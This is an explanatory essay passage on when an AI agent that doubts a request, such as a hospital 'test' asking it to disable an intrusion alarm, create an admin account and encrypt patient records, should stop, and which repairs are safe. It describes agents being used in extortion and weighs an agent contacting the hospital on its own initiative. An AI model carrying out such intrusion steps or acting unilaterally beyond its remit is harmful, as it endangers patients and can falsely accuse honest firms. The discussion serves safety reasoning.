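An agent that doubts a request should say so before starting work that is dangerous to leave half done, just as a builder who doubts that a customer owns the house should speak up before knocking down a supporting wall. Suppose the tester has asked the agent to switch off the hospital's intrusion alarm for ten minutes and create a temporary administrator's account. If the agent does both, then becomes suspicious and stops, the alarm stays off and a real intruder could use the account.

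Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider how reversible a harm is. For a long task, this suggests raising doubts before any step that the agent can't undo, even if the evidence is incomplete. If doubts arise later, the agent can turn the alarm back on and close the account before it stops, since neither step harms an honest user much.

In an extortion, stopping late is usually better than carrying on, but not always. If the agent has encrypted the hospital's patient records and stops before saving the key, the hospital loses the records for good, as JadePuffer's victim did. Saving the key before stopping would protect the hospital, but it might also give the extortionist something to sell.

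Other repairs are riskier because their effects depend on who the user is. Deleting the copied records would protect patients from an extortionist but might destroy a tester's evidence. If the agent wrote to the hospital on its own initiative, it might accuse an honest firm of a crime. The developer's staff are better placed to alert the hospital because they can compare accounts and contact the people involved. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in the cases it described in September 2026 and shared intelligence with the authorities and industry partners where appropriate.
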